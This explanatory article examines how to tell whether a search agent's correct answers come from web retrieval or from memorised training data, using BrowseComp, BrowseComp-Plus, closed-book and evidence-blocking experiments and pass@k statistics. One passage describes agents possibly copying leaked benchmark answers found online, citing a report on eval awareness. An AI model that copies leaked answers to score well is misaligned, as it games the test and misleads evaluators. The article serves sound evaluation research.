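# Telling Whether a Search Agent Answers from the Web or from Memory

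## Why a benchmark score does not show where an answer came from

A search agent is a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, that can search the web before it answers a question. OpenAI, Google and Perplexity offer such agents for research tasks. Developers compare them on benchmarks, which are sets of hard factual questions with known answers, and report the percentage each agent gets right.

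A benchmark score combines two abilities, finding facts through search and recalling them from training. Language models learn from enormous amounts of web text and can often produce a fact without looking it up. When an agent runs thirty searches and then names the right television series, it may have found the name on a page or recalled it from training. The difference matters to anyone who wants an agent to find last week's court filing, which the model could not have learned about in training.

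### What a search agent does

*Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (2026) describes a search agent with three actions: search, fetch and stop. A search sends a query to a search engine, which returns a ranked list of results, each with a title, an address and a snippet of text. A fetch opens one of the pages. The software adds whatever comes back to a running history, which the model reads before choosing its next action. When it chooses stop, it writes its answer.

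Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents*, write one step of this loop as

$$(\tau_t, a_t) \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid h_t)$$

Here $h_t$ is the history up to step $t$, $\tau_t$ is the reasoning the model writes at that step, $a_t$ is the action it takes, and $\pi_\theta$ is the model with weights $\theta$, the numbers fixed by training. The history contains everything the web has supplied so far, while the weights contain everything the model learned in training. Both affect every step, including the choice of search query. The six agents that Liu and colleagues tested made a median of 14 to 33 searches per question, though they opened only one to three pages in full and otherwise worked from snippets.

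A model's parametric knowledge, also called memory or recall, is what it can produce from $\theta$ alone. Researchers measure it with a closed-book test, in which the model gets the question and no tools. Outsiders usually don't know what a model trained on, but Gu, Jedidi and Lin (2026), in *NanoKnow*, studied nanochat, a family of small models whose whole training text is public. They took two older question sets and checked which answers appeared in that text. On questions for which they found no page giving the answer, a nanochat model with 1.9 billion weights got 0.8% exactly right in one set and 1.5% in the other. On questions for which they found such a page, it got about 20% and 11%. Accuracy was more than twice as high for answers that appeared in more than fifty documents as for answers that appeared in five or fewer. The smallest models, with about 560 million weights, recalled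 almost nothing however common the answer was.

How well a model recalls a fact depends on how often its training text repeated the fact and on how much the model can store. A model also can't recall facts newer than its training text. On questions about recent facts, *EvoBrowseComp* (2026) found that models without tools were right only around 1 to 5% of the time, regardless of their size.

### BrowseComp and BrowseComp-Plus

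Much of the evidence on search agents comes from BrowseComp, a set of 1,266 questions that Jason Wei and colleagues at OpenAI released in 2025. According to *Improving and Evaluating Open Deep Research Agents* (Allabadi, Bradbury and Malof, 2025), the writer of each question first picked a person, place or thing, then chose properties that together fitted only that one, and then asked which one it was. The answer to one question is the name of a short-lived 1990s television series whose cast included an actor born in Tennessee, an actor who had immigrated from the Caribbean, and an actor whose father had worked in law enforcement for more than thirty years.

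A question like this is hard to answer but easy to check. Checking a title against a cast list takes minutes, but finding the title could mean searching through thousands of actors. A model that already has a guess therefore needs only one or two searches to see whether it fits.

The writers also screened for difficulty. They kept a question only if another person could not answer it within ten minutes and neither ChatGPT, with or without browsing, nor an early version of OpenAI's Deep Research could answer it. Testing ChatGPT without browsing was a rough check that models at the time could not simply recall the answer, but later models might be able to.

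Allabadi and colleagues report that most systems in the original tests scored under 10% and that the best reached about 50%. In October 2026, Steel.dev's leaderboard listed Kimi K3, an open-weight model, at 91.2% and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 at 90.8%. Better searching could explain the rise, but so could larger computing budgets or models that know more to begin with.

BrowseComp comes with no web pages, and an agent under test searches the live web. In *BrowseComp-Plus*, Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025) replaced the web with a fixed corpus, a stored collection of documents that every agent searches. They gave OpenAI's o3 model each question and its answer and had it look for pages that supported each clue. Fourteen students then together spent over 400 hours checking whether the pages supported every clue and whether a person could answer the whole question from them. They kept 830 of the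 1,266 questions.

The corpus holds 100,195 documents, and later experiments rely heavily on their labels. A gold document is a page from which a reader can derive the correct answer, and each question has about three. The answer need not appear there word for word. For example, if a question asks how many papers somebody has published, a publication list with seven entries is a gold document for the answer "7". Each question has about six evidence documents, which include the gold documents and pages that support only some clue. The conference version of *BrowseComp-Plus* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a question that asks for the title of a publication on bread making. The page with the publication's abstract is gold. Two staff profiles, which show that one co-author taught in West Bengal and another holds a doctorate, are evidence but not gold.

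Most of the remaining documents are hard negatives, pages that look relevant to a question but do not support the correct answer. The team had GPT-4o split each question into about seven simpler queries, then collected the pages that Google returned for them.

On both benchmarks, a second language model compares the agent's final answer with the reference answer and marks it correct or incorrect. BrowseComp-Plus also reports how many evidence documents each agent retrieved, but that figure does not affect the accuracy score.

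### Four routes to one point

Take the television series again. An agent can arrive at the right title in at least four ways.

An agent asked to name a television series can arrive at the title in several ways. It may recall the title from its weights, in which case the search results make no difference, even if it ran searches. It may recall the title and then confirm it. In that case, the title appears in the model's reasoning before any page has mentioned it, and the agent searches for the series by name and reads the cast list. It may discover the title by starting with no candidate, looking up Tennessee-born television actors, and finding a series that fits in one actor's credits. Or it may copy the answer from a page that reproduces the benchmark's question with its solution. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) notes that BrowseComp answers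 have leaked onto the public web through academic papers, blog posts and GitHub issues.

Each of these earns one point. If *R* questions fall to recall alone, *C* to recall with confirmation, *D* to discovery and *L* to a leaked answer, then accuracy on *N* questions is

$$\frac{R + C + D + L}{N}$$

and a benchmark report gives only the total. A score of 60% fits an agent that discovered every answer it got right, and it fits one that discovered none.

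*Evaluating the Search Agent in a Parallel World* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2026) argues that it is often unclear whether a model solved a question by using its tools or by reciting an obscure memorised fact. The paper calls this "attribution ambiguity" and introduces a test built around invented future events to avoid it. *Information-Seeking Agents in the Wild* (Dammu, 2026) adds that a static score can also hide leaked benchmark material.

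This ambiguity makes it harder for researchers to compare search methods. *Think Big, Search Small* (2026) compared ways of dividing search work between models, and needed one fixed model to write the final answers. Without retrieval, a DeepSeek model matched the reference answer exactly on 36.65% of 3,869 test questions. If that model had written the final answers, researchers could not have told whether a correct answer came from better searching or from the model's memory. The study instead used Qwen3-32B, which scored 18.58% without retrieval, and took this as confirmation that Qwen's correct answers depended on the retrieved evidence. That conclusion is too strong. Switching models reduced the problem, but Qwen could still answer nearly a fifth of the questions from memory.

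Checking whether an agent retrieved the right page does not show whether its answer came from the web or from memory. Liu and colleagues examined 366 questions in BrowseComp-Plus for which some of their agents had retrieved a gold document and others had not. Agents that had retrieved one answered correctly 73.8% of the time, compared with 2.2% for the others. Liu and colleagues treat the 2.2% as a limit on closed-book answering, and it does show that these agents rarely answered correctly without retrieving a gold document. But an agent that remembers the title of the series can search for it and retrieve the gold document, and its correct answer then counts toward the 73.8%. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their figures cannot separate skill at writing queries from the use of the model's own knowledge in writing them.

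Partial memories make the routes even harder to tell apart. A model might be unable to name the series but recall that a certain actor grew up in Tennessee, and search for that actor's credits. The page supplies the title, but the agent might never have opened it without the recalled detail. Under the definitions above, this is discovery because the agent had no answer beforehand, but it still relied on training to find one.

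### Frozen questions and frozen pages

People who call a benchmark a snapshot can mean that its questions and answers date from one moment and developers reuse them for every later model, which makes it a static benchmark. They can also mean that the pages date from one moment, as they do in a fixed corpus. BrowseComp has fixed questions but uses the live web, while BrowseComp-Plus keeps both the questions and the pages fixed.

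Freezing the pages and the search engine means that when two agents score differently on a benchmark, the difference comes from the agents. Chen, Ma and colleagues found that GPT-5 answered 55.9% of the BrowseComp-Plus questions correctly with BM25, an old method that ranks documents by matching words, and 70.1% with a neural search model called Qwen3-Embedding-8B. With Google's search service it scored 59.9%. The model was the same each time, so the 14-point spread came from the search engine and the pages behind it. On the live web, both change without notice. Sites add and delete pages, and search companies do not publish how they rank them.

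The models may still differ in what they remember, because freezing the pages does not change $\theta$. A model that could name the television series from memory while searching the live web can also do so while searching 100,195 stored documents. Chen, Ma and colleagues also made sure that the collection contains supporting pages for every question, so there are always pages that confirm a correct answer from memory.

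Benchmark questions that stay fixed also get easier over time. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) describes successive model versions absorbing the facts behind a static benchmark. BrowseComp's questions have not changed since 2025, but newer models train on more recent web pages, which can repeat facts that were once rare. Gu and colleagues' results with nanochat suggest that the more documents state a fact, the more likely a model is to recall it. A new fan page about a forgotten series can therefore make a question easier to answer from memory, even if the question itself never leaks.

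Changes to the live web can also make a benchmark's fixed questions easier, even for a model that remembers nothing. Chen, Shen and colleagues use the term "difficulty collapse" for cases where a new page puts the scattered clues in one place, so a single lookup replaces a long search. They also describe "fact drift", which lowers scores because the true answer changes while the benchmark still marks the old one as correct. A fixed corpus, like the one in BrowseComp-Plus, keeps out new pages but doesn't prevent newer models from remembering answers. As BrowseComp-Plus ages, its rising scores may therefore come partly from memory, which the accuracy figures would not show.

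### What caused the answer, and what the web was worth

People tend to confuse what made an agent give a particular answer with how far its benchmark score would fall without web access. The second question can have a definite answer even when the first has none.

For a single answer, *ContextCite* (2024) distinguishes contributive attribution, which identifies the sources that caused a model to make a statement, from corroborative attribution, which identifies sources that support the statement. An agent that recalls the series and then cites a cast list has given a corroborating source. The citation is accurate, but it does not show that the page helped produce the answer.

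The natural way to look for a cause is the "but-for" test. *A Communication-First Account of Explanation* (2025) gives the example of Alice, who got a tan in Rome. She would not have tanned if she had not been in Rome, so being in Rome was a cause. For a search agent, the test would be to remove the web page and see whether the answer changes.

The but-for test breaks down when two causes would each have been enough, which philosophers call overdetermination. *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality* (2017) gives an example in which Jane and Julie both poison Bob, and Julie's dose alone is enough to kill him. Bob would have died without Jane's poison, so Jane's act fails the test. If Jane's dose was also enough, Julie's act fails it too, and by that reasoning neither of them killed Bob. The paper distinguishes overdetermination from preemption, where one act causes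 the outcome and keeps the other from contributing.

Suppose a search agent could get the title of a series either from the model's weights or from a page in the corpus. If the page is deleted, the agent still answers correctly from memory. If the memory could be removed, the agent would find the page. The model may have settled on the title before its first search, or it may have read the page first and never needed to recall the title. The but-for test, which checks whether removing a source changes the answer, gives the same result in both cases, so it can't show which source the agent used.

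This problem is probably not rare. When Chen, Ma and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 all the supporting pages for each question in BrowseComp-Plus, it answered 93.49% correctly, so the pages are enough for a capable model to answer nearly every question. Any question that such a model can also answer from memory may be overdetermined. *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models* (2026) avoids this problem by building pairs of examples in which the model has only one source available when it writes, either the supplied text or its own memory. Each example can then be clearly labeled with its source, but the setting is unlike ordinary search, where both sources are present.

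Running the same agent on the same questions with and without tools shows how much search changes its score on the whole benchmark. If *b* is the number of questions it gets right only with tools and *c* is the number it gets right only without them, the difference between the two scores, the search gain, is *b* − *c*. *c* can be above zero. *When Iterative RAG Beats Ideal Evidence* (2026) found questions that models answered correctly from memory but got wrong with retrieval on, apparently because they dropped a correct answer in favour of misleading text. A search gain of 20 questions could therefore mean 20 gained and none lost, or 30 gained and 10 lost. The questions an agent gets right both ways, which include those with overdetermined answers, cancel out in the subtraction.

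### Two agents with the same score

Two agents can get the same score even if one relies much more on memory than the other. In an invented example, agents A and B each answer 100 questions with web access, and each gets 60 right. Agent A recalled 40 of its correct answers, whether or not it then confirmed them, and discovered the other 20 by searching. Agent B recalled 5 and discovered 55. Neither agent came across a leaked answer, and searching never led either one to abandon a correct answer it remembered.

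| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct by recall | 40 | 5 |
| Correct by discovery | 20 | 55 |
| Score with the web | 60 | 60 |
| Score without the web | 40 | 5 |
| Discoveries among questions not recalled | 20 of 60 (33%) | 55 of 95 (58%) |
| Expected score on 100 new questions that neither can recall | 33 | 58 |

Agents A and B would be tied on a leaderboard, but without web access, A would lose a third of its score and B would lose nearly all of it. On 100 new questions about things that weren't in either model's training data, B should score about 25 points higher than A.

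The last row assumes that the questions an agent happened to recall were no easier or harder to find on the web than the others. This is uncertain because the agent might also have been able to find the answers it recalled. Agent A never had to search for its 40 recalled answers, so its score doesn't show how many it could have found. On a new set of questions of the same difficulty, it would score 60 if it could have found all of them and 20 if it could have found none. Agent B would score between 55 and 60, because only 5 of its answers are in doubt. Agent A might therefore score anywhere from 40 points below B to 5 points above it. Finding out would require new questions or a way to disable recall on the old ones.

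Real agents with similar scores on one benchmark can differ more widely on questions about recent facts. *LiveBrowseComp* compares scores on BrowseComp with scores on 335 questions that depend on facts published in the 90 days before the researchers built the set. DeepSeek V4 Pro and MiniMax M2.5 score 61.4% and 60.4% on BrowseComp, but 38.3% and 28.0% on the recent facts. An older model, DeepSeek v3.2, scores nine points below MiniMax M2.5 on BrowseComp and nearly ten points above it on the recent facts. People searching by hand solved about the same share of both sets, 30% and 31%, so the new questions do not seem to be harder to research. Some of the change in ranking may still come from how well each model handles fresh news pages and database entries, a skill that has little to do with memory.

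## Removing the tools: the closed-book test

One way to measure how much a search agent depends on the web is to give it the same questions again without its tools, as a closed-book test. Everything else should stay the same, including the number of attempts, the answer format and the judge that marks the answers. Otherwise the search gain, which is the difference between the two scores, will reflect more than the effect of the tools.

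### Running the test

*LiveBrowseComp* ran the test on six recent models and four benchmarks: BrowseComp; a Chinese counterpart, BrowseComp-ZH; Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of expert-level academic questions; and GAIA, a set of tasks for AI assistants that use tools. Each model made four attempts at every question with tools and four without. The researchers counted a question as solved if at least one of the four attempts was right, a measure known as pass@4.

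The closed-book prompt instructed the models to check each clue against their memory, commit to a candidate that fit most of the clues, and make an educated guess when unsure. This prompt should produce more correct answers than one that allows "I don't know" as an answer.

The two conditions differed in more than the tools. With tools, an agent could take up to 250 steps and keep a history of up to 256,000 tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Without them, MiniMax M2.5 could give only one reply of up to 8,192 tokens, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro one of up to 16,384. The researchers also switched off DeepSeek's step-by-step reasoning and did not control MiniMax's, while the Kimi and GLM models reasoned at length before answering. A model that works through the clues may remember more, so DeepSeek's closed-book score is probably too low and its search gain too high.

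Searching may also help a model in ways that have little to do with the facts it finds. In *AgentIdeaBench*, Mo, Zheng and colleagues (2026) asked 28 models to propose research ideas and had other models score the ideas out of ten. Ideas from memory alone averaged 4.82, ideas from a supplied reading list 4.72, and ideas that followed the model's own literature search 5.05. The researchers then gave each model a fixed reading list of up to ten papers from its own search, and the average was only 4.80. Most of the small gain therefore seems to have come from searching and reading in steps. This may not carry over to BrowseComp, where one page can answer a question, because a research idea has no single correct answer. But it suggests that some of the gain from search may not come from information on the web.

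### What models answered without tools

Across the 24 combinations of model and benchmark in *LiveBrowseComp*, closed-book pass@4 ranged from 20.4% to 62.0% and averaged 38.9%. Kimi K2.6 scored highest, on BrowseComp-ZH. On BrowseComp, MiniMax M2.5 solved 44.5% of the questions without looking anything up, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro solved 20.4%.

When OpenAI released BrowseComp in 2025, it reported near-zero scores for models such as GPT-4o without browsing. Chen and colleagues got a similar result that year with Qwen3-32B, which answered 3.49% of the BrowseComp-Plus questions correctly when paired with the word-matching search engine BM25. Qwen could search, so this was not a closed-book test, but Qwen averaged fewer than one search per question and so had little besides its memory to work with.

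The rise from almost nothing to 44.5% overstates how much more the newer models know. BrowseComp's writers threw out questions that ChatGPT could answer, which kept the early scores of OpenAI's models low, but they did not screen the questions against MiniMax or DeepSeek. The newer scores also count the best of four attempts. Still, these differences are unlikely to explain the whole rise, because newer models have trained on more of the web.

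The closed-book test can't show how an answer got into a model's weights. Since BrowseComp answers have leaked onto the public web, a model may have trained on a page that gives the question and its solution. Or it may have learned the underlying facts from ordinary pages and put them together. It would get the same closed-book score either way. *LiveBrowseComp* plausibly argues that a model with broad knowledge can solve even questions that never leaked.

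With tools, MiniMax scored 73.0% on BrowseComp, a search gain of 28.5 points, and DeepSeek scored 69.8%, a gain of 49.4 points. The models are about three points apart with tools and 24 points apart without them, much like the invented agents A and B above. The different reasoning settings may account for some of the 24-point gap.

Gains on HLE were much smaller. Seed 2.0, a ByteDance model, solved 50.2% of the questions without tools and gained 8.0 points with them. Kimi K2.6 gained 9.0 points and MiniMax 5.8. These small gains don't show that the models had memorised the answers, because many HLE questions call for a calculation or a proof, which a model can work out from general knowledge and which a web page may not help with. Some agents could also run Python code, so even these gains may not come entirely from search.

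### What the search gain leaves open

A model's scores with and without tools set limits on how many questions it solves only with tools and how many only without them, but the search gain doesn't give either number.

Let *u* be the percentage of questions a model solves unaided and *t* the percentage it solves with tools. The overlap, meaning the percentage it solves both ways, can't be larger than the smaller of the two scores. It also has a minimum. Adding *u* and *t* counts the overlap twice, and a model can't solve more than 100% of the questions, so any excess over 100 must be overlap:

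$$\max(0,\; u + t - 100) \;\le\; \text{overlap} \;\le\; \min(u,\, t)$$

MiniMax's two scores, 44.5% and 73.0%, add up to 117.5%, so it solved at least 17.5% of the questions both ways. DeepSeek's scores add up to only 90.2%, so it could have solved none of the questions both ways.

| BrowseComp, pass@4 | MiniMax M2.5 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Solved without tools | 44.5% | 20.4% |
| Solved with tools | 73.0% | 69.8% |
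| Search gain | 28.5 points | 49.4 points |
| Solved both ways | 17.5% to 44.5% | 0% to 20.4% |
| Solved only with tools | 28.5% to 55.5% | 49.4% to 69.8% |
| Solved only without tools | 0% to 27.0% | 0% to 20.4% |
| Share of successes with tools that the model had not solved closed-book | 39% to 76% | 71% to 100% |

The share of MiniMax's successes that it achieved only with tools could be well under half or about three quarters, since both are consistent with its search gain of 28.5 points.

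The high ends of these ranges are unlikely. To reach 76%, MiniMax would have to fail with tools on 27% of all the questions despite solving them without tools, and that is more than half of the questions it could answer from memory. Search does sometimes lead a model away from a correct answer, but probably not that often. If success from memory and success with tools were independent, MiniMax would solve about 32.5% of the questions both ways, and its share would be about 55%. The two are probably positively correlated, because well-known subjects are easier both to remember and to look up, and an agent that remembers an answer can search for it by name. A positive correlation would make the overlap larger and the share smaller, so MiniMax's share is more likely to lie between 39% and 55%, and DeepSeek's, by the same reasoning, between 71% and 80%.

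Researchers could replace these ranges with exact counts by publishing which questions each model solved in each condition. This would take no new experiments.

### Four attempts and lucky guesses

Pass@4 makes a model look more knowledgeable than it would to somebody who asked it once. Suppose a question asks for a year, and the model can narrow the answer down to five years but no further. If it picks one at random each time, it has a 20% chance of being right on any one attempt. Its chance of being right at least once in four attempts is

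$$1 - (1 - 0.2)^4 \approx 0.59$$

so it would probably get credit for a fact it doesn't know. A model with a 13.7% chance on every attempt at every question would match MiniMax's closed-book score of 44.5%.

MiniMax is surely not that uniform. It may answer some questions correctly every time and others never. Its mean accuracy over the four attempts (avg@4) would also be 44.5% if it got each solved question right all four times, but only 11.1% if it got each one right once. With tools, its avg@4 on BrowseComp was 60.4%, so its search gain for a single attempt could be from about 16 to 49 points. DeepSeek's avg@4 with tools was 61.4%, which puts its gain between 41 and 56 points. DeepSeek still probably gained more from its tools than MiniMax did, but the ranges overlap.

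*LIVESEARCHBENCH* (2025) shows how strongly the number of attempts affects such comparisons. On six older sets of questions, the researchers gave models *k* attempts without search and one attempt with it, and calculated

$$\Delta_k = \text{Pass@}k_{\text{no search}} - \text{Pass@}1_{\text{search}}$$

A positive result means the unaided attempts did better. On Natural Questions and TriviaQA, where one fact usually answers the question, the unaided models caught up quickly as *k* increased. On the four sets that require combining several facts, the unaided models often did better than the models with search once *k* was large.

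*LIVESEARCHBENCH* takes this as a sign that many of the answers were already in the models' memory. That is partly right, since a model can't produce an obscure name it has never come across, however many attempts it gets. But a model with search would also do better with more attempts, and the comparison gives it only one. Also, someone who gets ten different answers from an unaided model can't tell which one is right without looking it up.

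Search made a large difference when models answered each question only once. *LIVESEARCHBENCH* also built questions from facts that editors had added to Wikidata, a public database, in late 2021. The models had probably seen these facts in training. Qwen2.5-14B got 20.9% of the questions exactly right when it answered directly and 52.8% when it could read retrieved passages.

*LiveBrowseComp* largely avoids this problem by allowing four attempts both with and without tools. Comparing MiniMax's four attempts without tools to its average single attempt with tools would have reduced its measured search gain from 28.5 points to 15.9, even though the model's answers were the same.

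The guesses that earn credit under pass@4 depend on knowledge. With the same closed-book prompt, every model scored below 2% on questions about very recent facts, so guessing from a question's wording rarely works. Pass@4 overstates how often a model would be right without the web. But a search agent can look up each of its guesses, so pass@4 may be a reasonable estimate of how often an agent could start with the right answer among them and use search to confirm it.

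### The gain on a single question

Even a published list of solved questions would include some answered correctly by chance. Language models usually pick their words partly at random, so the same model can answer a question correctly once and incorrectly the next time. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of answering a question correctly whether or not it searches. If researchers run it once each way, there is a 25% chance that search will appear to help and a 25% chance that it will appear to hurt.

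Ning, Li and Kong (2026), in *SearchHorizonBench*, dealt with this by repeating the runs. They gave a DeepSeek model 1,632 questions from HotpotQA and MuSiQue, which require combining facts from Wikipedia. The model answered each question four times without search and four times with up to three searches. On a question about the birthplace of Leonard Nathan, it was right once in four attempts without search and all four times with it. A single pair of runs would have shown no difference if the run without search had been the one correct attempt.

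Four runs with the tools and four without are still too few to measure the gain on one question well. If the true success rate were 50% in both conditions, the measured gain would typically be off by about 35 percentage points. But with many questions, we can estimate how much the true gains vary.

If $p_S$ is the model's chance of success with search and $p_T$ its chance without, the true gain is $\Delta = p_S - p_T$. Squaring the observed difference gives too large an estimate of $\Delta^2$, because luck also drives the two averages apart. Ning and colleagues avoided this by multiplying the results of different runs. If *s* of the four runs with search were correct and *n* of the four without, their estimate for a question works out as

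$$\frac{s(s-1)}{12} + \frac{n(n-1)}{12} - \frac{sn}{8}$$

The first two terms are the shares of pairs of different runs in which both answers were correct, and the last is twice the product of the two averages. If the luck in one run has nothing to do with the luck in another, the estimate is right on average. Over all the questions, its mean was 0.0490, and the mean gain was 0.0568. The variance of the true gains is then

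$$0.0490 - 0.0568^2 \approx 0.0458$$

which corresponds to a standard deviation of 21.4 percentage points around a mean gain of only 5.7.

So the effect of search differs greatly from one question to the next, even after accounting for luck. The figures don't show how the gains and losses are spread across questions. The model could gain about 86 points on one question in fifteen and nothing on the rest, or search could often help a little and sometimes do harm.

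Ning and colleagues also tried to predict which questions search would help with, using the model's forecasts of its own success, the type of question and other features available before the answer. None of the methods explained even 2% of the variation in gains from search. It therefore seems hard to tell in advance which questions need the web, and researchers who want to know will have to run the model several times both with and without search.

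These questions are much easier than BrowseComp's. On a similar set of 400, the model was right 69.4% of the time without search and 73.6% with it. Repeated queries returned the same stored results, so the experiment excludes variation caused by changes to the web. Gains on BrowseComp could be even less consistent, because an agent that makes thirty searches has many more points at which its runs can differ.

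### What a closed-book success shows about the run with tools

*LiveBrowseComp* argues that if an agent answers correctly with all its tools removed, "the success cannot be attributed to retrieval". This is true of the closed-book run, in which the agent retrieved nothing, but the agent may still have relied on retrieval when it answered the same question with tools.

On the BrowseComp question about the television series, a model without tools might go through the shows it knows and name the right one on its third attempt. With tools, it might start by looking up actors from Tennessee and find the title in a list of credits before recalling the series. The prompts make this difference more likely because the closed-book prompt asked for a best guess, while the standard prompt for the search agents told them to cross-check sources and avoid unsupported speculation. MiniMax's closed-book score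 shows that it could have produced 44.5% of the answers from memory in four attempts, but not that 44.5 of its 73.0 points with tools came from memory.

A closed-book failure is just as hard to interpret. A model may be unable to recall a title but recognise it in a search result. A partial memory may also help it write a good query. Questions that a model solves only with tools can therefore still depend heavily on its memory, so their share in the table above does not measure discovery.

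An agent may also search when it doesn't need to. *Think Big, Search Small* started with 4,125 questions and removed 256 that the agent had answered without sending a query. The researchers considered those questions solvable from memory, though the agent could have answered them incorrectly. The bigger problem is that the filter kept every question the agent searched for but could have answered from memory.

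An agent can also fail to use what it remembers. *LiveBrowseComp* left search on but deleted the pages that supported the answers, and every model tested scored lower than it had with no tools.

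## Leaving search on but deleting the evidence

Closed-book testing removes the search engine, the pages and the long sequence of steps, whereas evidence blocking removes only the pages that support the correct answer. With those pages blocked, an agent that needs them should fail, but one that remembers the answer could still give it.

### Six agents without the supporting pages

*LiveBrowseComp* ran this experiment on BrowseComp-Plus, whose labels show which pages to delete. The researchers built a search index without the gold or evidence documents. Each question has about six of these, so the index omits roughly 5,000 of the 100,195 documents and keeps the hard negatives and irrelevant pages.

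*In-Context Credit Assignment via the Core* (2026) shows the documents behind an example question. The question describes a CEO whose sister co-founded a film streaming service, and asks how old another woman's mother was when that woman was born. The gold document gives the mother's age as 21, and an evidence document mentions the sister's company. A hard negative mentions 21-year-old twins. With the evidence blocked, an agent could still find the twins but not the mother's age.

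The table shows the share of questions that each model solved at least once in four attempts.

| Model | Closed-book | Evidence blocked | Blocked score as a share of closed-book |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 5.0 | 21.3% | 7.4% | 35% |
| GLM 5.1 | 23.3% | 9.4% | 40% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 44.5% | 8.0% | 18% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 19.7% | 2.8% | 14% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 25.5% | 2.3% | 9% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 22.5% | 7.0% | 31% |
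| Mean | 26.1% | 6.2% | 24% |

On average, the models lost about three quarters of their closed-book score. If both columns cover the same questions, MiniMax failed all four blocked attempts on at least 82% of the questions it had solved from memory. The blocked scores may be slightly too high. Chen, Ma and colleagues describe no human check of the hard negatives, so a few may contain the answer.

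The researchers do not state whether the two columns cover the same questions. The blocked runs could use only the 830 questions in BrowseComp-Plus, but the closed-book runs may have used all 1,266 in BrowseComp. DeepSeek's closed-book score is 22.5% here and 20.4% in the BrowseComp results, while MiniMax's is 44.5% in both.

A mismatch could not fully explain MiniMax's drop, though. A score of 44.5% on 1,266 questions means about 563 correct answers. Even if those included all 436 questions that BrowseComp-Plus leaves out, MiniMax would still have solved about 127 of the other 830, or 15%, which is nearly twice its blocked score. The other models' scores are too low for the same calculation to rule out a mismatch. But BrowseComp-Plus mostly leaves out questions for which o3 or the student annotators could not gather supporting pages, and I see no reason why a model would remember those answers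 especially well.

### Intrinsic knowledge dependence

*LiveBrowseComp* attributes the drop to what it calls intrinsic knowledge dependence. On this account, an agent guesses an answer from memory and then searches mainly to confirm it. When the supporting pages are gone, the agent can't confirm its guess, and it neither returns to that guess nor finds a better lead. Asked about the 1990s television series, it might think of the right title, search for the cast, find only pages about other shows, and abandon that title.

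The researchers also traced the agents' queries and concluded that more than half started from the model's own ideas, which fits this account. They argue that a robust agent would discount uninformative results and keep a plausible answer.

Whether an agent should keep such an answer depends on what the user wants. Someone checking a legal citation would probably rather hear that the agent found nothing than get an unconfirmed guess. But the judge marks both missing and wrong answers as incorrect, so a blocked score of 6.2% could come from agents that confidently named the wrong series, declined to answer, or never finished.

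### Other explanations for the drop

Pages that look relevant may lead a model to abandon a correct answer. In *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?*, Pagadala, Rao and Ganguly (2026) tested something similar without search. They collected wrong closed-book answers from four open-weight models and put each one back into the conversation as the model's own unsure guess. In some runs they added pages that were on topic but contained neither the guess nor the correct answer.

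Qwen3.5 repeated its guess in 63.2% of responses without pages and in 15.8% with the unhelpful pages. Gemma's rate fell from 78.2% to 30.9% and Nemotron's from 90.2% to 64.0%. The models often abandoned their guesses even though the pages did not contradict them. With these pages, Gemma and Qwen3.5 frequently declined to answer, while Nemotron almost always answered and often gave a different answer. All of these guesses were wrong, and a model might be less likely to abandon a correct one.

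Search agents often fail to finish with the right answer even when they start with it as a guess and can search the pages that would confirm it. In another experiment, Pagadala and colleagues gave two agents the correct answer as an uncertain guess and let them search BrowseComp-Plus with nothing deleted. Qwen3.5 finished with the correct answer in 46% of runs and Nemotron in 34%, compared with 29% and 13% when they started without a guess.

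Some of those agents never gave an answer. In a smaller set of runs with a limit of 20 rounds, Nemotron produced no answer the scoring software could read in 118 of 203 runs, and in 106 of those it had used every round. Asking for a final answer did not always help. In 19 of 51 runs, Nemotron had the decisive passage from the start, searched until it reached the limit, and returned nothing when asked to conclude.

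The agents in *LiveBrowseComp* could take far more steps, up to 250, and were asked for an answer at the end. But blocking probably made their runs longer. Liu and colleagues found that incorrect runs on the full corpus were 1.9 to 2.9 times as long as correct ones. They also found that Kimi K2.6 ended without an answer in 16.5% of runs and GLM 5.1 in 9.8%, but DeepSeek V4 Pro in only 0.7%. Unless blocking made DeepSeek fail to finish much more often, unfinished runs explain little of its drop from 22.5% to 7.0%.

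I think the difference in prompts matters more. The closed-book instructions were to give a best guess, while the search instructions for GLM, MiniMax and DeepSeek were to avoid speculation and answer once they had collected enough information. With the evidence blocked, they would never have enough. The final request was for an answer based on the information they had gathered, which doesn't call for a guess from memory either. An agent that followed these instructions strictly would decline nearly every question and score close to zero, no matter how much it remembered.

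Agents do decline questions like these. In *From Crawled to Published* (2025), a web agent tried to answer BrowseComp-Plus questions using the live web instead of the fixed corpus. In 33 of its 63 failures, it reported that it could find nothing that fit all the clues.

But search does not always make models more cautious. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (Xie, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on questions with no correct answer, such as who won the 2030 World Cup. On average, the models declined to answer 54.7% of these without search and 47.7% with it. The Kimi models in *LiveBrowseComp* lost the largest share of their closed-book scores but used a different search prompt, so the warning against speculation can't explain every model's drop unless Kimi's prompt had a similar effect.

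### Conditions that would separate the explanations

Researchers could test these explanations by repeating the blocked runs with one change at a time.

| Change to the blocked runs | What a much higher score would suggest |
|---|---|
| Tell the agent to give its best guess if it finds no support | The original prompt discouraged answers from memory |
| Delete the hard negatives too, leaving only irrelevant pages | Pages that looked relevant misled the agent |
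| Stop the agent after five searches and ask for its answer | Long searches used up the budget or buried the answer |
| Show the agent its own closed-book answer before it concludes | The agent had not recalled the answer, or had lost track of it |

Running the closed-book test with the search prompt's warning against speculation would also help. If MiniMax then scored about 8% without any tools, its low blocked score would be very little evidence about search. A simpler step would be to publish how many of the existing blocked runs ended in a wrong answer, a refusal or no answer.

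### When the search tool reports that it found nothing

Ordinary search tools return their best matches even when none of them contains the answer. In *Search Engines Never Say No*, Chandradevan, Ghosh and Selvendran (2026) tested what agents do when the tool instead reports that it found no answer. Their tests included two changes similar to those in the table: changing the instructions and removing the misleading pages.

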